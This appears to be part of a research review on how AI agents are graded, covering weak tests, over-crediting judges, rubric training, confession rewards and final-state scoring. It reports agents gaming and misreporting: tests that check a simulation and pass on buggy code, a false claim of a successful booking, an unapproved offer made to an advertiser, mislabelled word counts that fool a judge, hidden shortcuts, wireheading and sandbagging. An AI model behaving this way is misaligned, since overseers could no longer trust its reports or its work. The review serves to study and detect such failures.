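*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes coding agents whose tests could not tell whether the bug was fixed. Gao searched 2,283 submissions for scripts that tested a simulation instead of the real code, and confirmed five cases. All five scripts passed on the agent's version of the code, the official repair, and the original code with the bug still in it. Two of the agents submitted their work after the simulation succeeded, and the other three ran out of budget. One script loaded the real software but supplied the results of a database query itself, so the faulty code never ran.

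Official tests can have the same problem. In one issue in Django, a web framework, a "flush" command failed to make waiting output appear immediately. An agent made the program flush after every write but left the command itself broken. The project's test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The agent's version passed because each write caused a flush. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the flush command, that version failed. It also crashed on a type of output that had worked before.

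A judge may also read too much into a passing test. Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked what the records established. The models returned 122 pass-or-fail labels, all correct, but only 95 of the 128 responses also reported the facts correctly and claimed no more than the test had shown. Sixteen got facts wrong, and another 11 claimed too much.

These cases show that weak tests occur but not how common they are. Gao also didn't tell agents that a judge would reward tests, so it is unknown whether such a reward leads to more weak tests. DeepSeek v4 Pro chose a check that covered only the files in the current change, which suggests that a reward could have this effect.

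A grader can expose some weak tests by running them on the original code. A test for the reported bug should fail there, and this check would have caught all five of Gao's scripts. But not every test should have to fail on the original code. The original date function handled 29 February correctly, and the agent's rewrite broke it. A leap-year test would therefore pass on the original, even though it is the most useful test in the example.

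If the agent wrote tests to guard against new faults, the grader can insert a fault and see whether those tests fail. This is called mutation testing. Barres and colleagues validated their checks similarly, by confirming that each of 690 deliberately wrong workdays failed the checks written for it. The method needs extra runs, and the grader still has to choose suitable faults. A grader that thinks of the leap-year fault could also test the delivered function for it directly, so mutation testing is most useful when a developer wants to reward careful testing as well as correct work.

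### Deriving the rubric from known outcomes

A developer can derive a rubric from runs whose outcomes are already known instead of writing one by hand. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) start with a general rubric and have a judge score a set of these runs. A model then rewrites the rubric using the runs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. After many rounds, the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of runs.

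Quinn and colleagues tested the method on customer-service runs, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both agent and judge. Of 52 failed runs, the judge accepted nine with the general rubric and six with the new rubric. This is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues say the judge accepted failures about half as often. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.25). In a shopping benchmark, accepted failures fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

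The judge was also too harsh. With either rubric, it rejected eight of the ten successful runs. It matched the true outcome in 77% of runs with the new rubric, while a judge that rejected everything would have matched it in 84%.

The new rubric caught three runs. In one, a booking tool returned an error and the agent reported a successful booking, so the failure was plainly visible. In another, the agent explained how much a customer would save by downgrading some tickets but never downgraded them. In the third, it promised a certificate without verifying the order. The last two failures were omissions, which judges often overlook.

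However, one of the new rubric's five criteria is error-free tool use. A judge that applied it literally would mark down the fixed run for its failed leap-year test. In principle, training a rubric on known outcomes could prevent this, because the fixed run would be labeled "success". But the training set would need successful runs that contain repaired errors, and just 12 of the 85 training runs were successes. Quinn and colleagues don't report how the judge treated repaired errors. A developer who wanted to reduce both over-crediting and over-punishing would have to include enough successful runs with repaired errors and measure over-crediting and over-punishing separately.

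### Rewarding an honest report separately

When one score covers both the work and the report, an agent that admits a failure can lose points for the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. After the model has given its main answer, a system message asks for a confession, which is a second output with three parts:

- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met
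- an assessment of whether it met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That reward applies only to the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it and keep any reward it got by cheating. By contrast, in the Gemini 4 Argon incident, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts less often.

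The separation also prevents a model from raising its main reward by praising itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) shows that when a model's own grade served as its reward, the reward rose faster than the model's accuracy. This gap did not appear when the model still graded itself but its reward depended only on whether its answer was correct.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share among responses that broke an instruction would be higher. If half of the responses broke one, for example, it would be 8.8%.

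Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model can usually earn the confession reward more easily by being honest than by deceiving the confession judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. Verifying it should be easy, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

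An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to label sentences with the required word count even when it was wrong, and the judge's verdicts on the main answers became less accurate. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

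In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that models that had misbehaved became more likely to state clearly that they had broken an instruction. Before training, they more often said they weren't sure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of whether models deliberately underperformed. Many models in that test admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

Confessions could help with the untested run if the agent reports that it never tried a leap day. It is much less likely to report the fault itself, which it doesn't know about. According to OpenAI, nearly all missed confessions came from models that had misunderstood the instructions or hadn't realised they had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may not confess to things that nobody thought to ask about. A developer could therefore ask specifically which tests the agent left out, which it should be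 able to tell from its own transcript.

Even if its confession were complete and accurate, the agent would still have an incentive to skip the test. If an over-crediting judge gives the untested run 0.80, the agent keeps that score after admitting that it didn't try a leap day. Lowering the score in response would again give the agent a reason not to confess. Instead, the developer could use confessions to find weaknesses in the judge, or run independent tests on samples of both confessed and unconfessed work.

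The method needs an extra output and a second score for each run, but no labels showing what the model did, so developers could use it throughout training. OpenAI describes it as a proof of concept with limited training. The tests measured how often models confessed, not whether they did more checking. The user normally reads the reply and not the confession, so the reply still has to mention that 29 February doesn't work.

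### Scoring only the final state

A grader that looks only at the delivered function has no basis for scoring the fixed run below the clean run. Rewards for agents that operate graphical interfaces often work this way. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes typical runs of 50 to 200 steps in which the agent gets 1 for completing the task and 0 for every earlier step, so an early mistake doesn't lower the total reward if the agent finishes the task.

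Judging the final result works best when a program can inspect it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such programs with a model judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions, then examined selected screenshots. The programs agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while the judge agreed on 95. The judge did worse partly because screenshots show only some of the evidence, such as the last few lines of a terminal. A judge that sees only the final product and can't run it would still give untested work too much credit.

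Scoring only the final state also makes it harder for an agent to learn which steps were useful, and hides partial progress unless the developer adds partial credit.

More seriously, the grader misses harmful steps that don't affect the final state. In Mohammadi's support desk, it would pass all 25 runs in which the agent refunded the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible. Mohammadi recommends reporting a judge's detection rates separately for faults that change the outcome and faults that don't, which would show how much such a grader misses.

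Sometimes an agent corrects a mistake too late. In one run of the television task, the model Astra 6.2 offered the advertiser a slot without approval and later explained that no replacement date had been confirmed. By then, the advertiser was treating the slot as available. By contrast, the faulty table of month lengths in the fixed run existed only in the agent's working copy, and the agent replaced it before anyone used the function.

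A grader can treat these cases differently by scoring the final state of the work and penalising a short list of actions even if the agent reverses them. The agent would then still lose points for the unauthorised offer, but not for the failed leap-year test. In *CoworkerBench*, 28.6% of the checks concern things the agent must not do.
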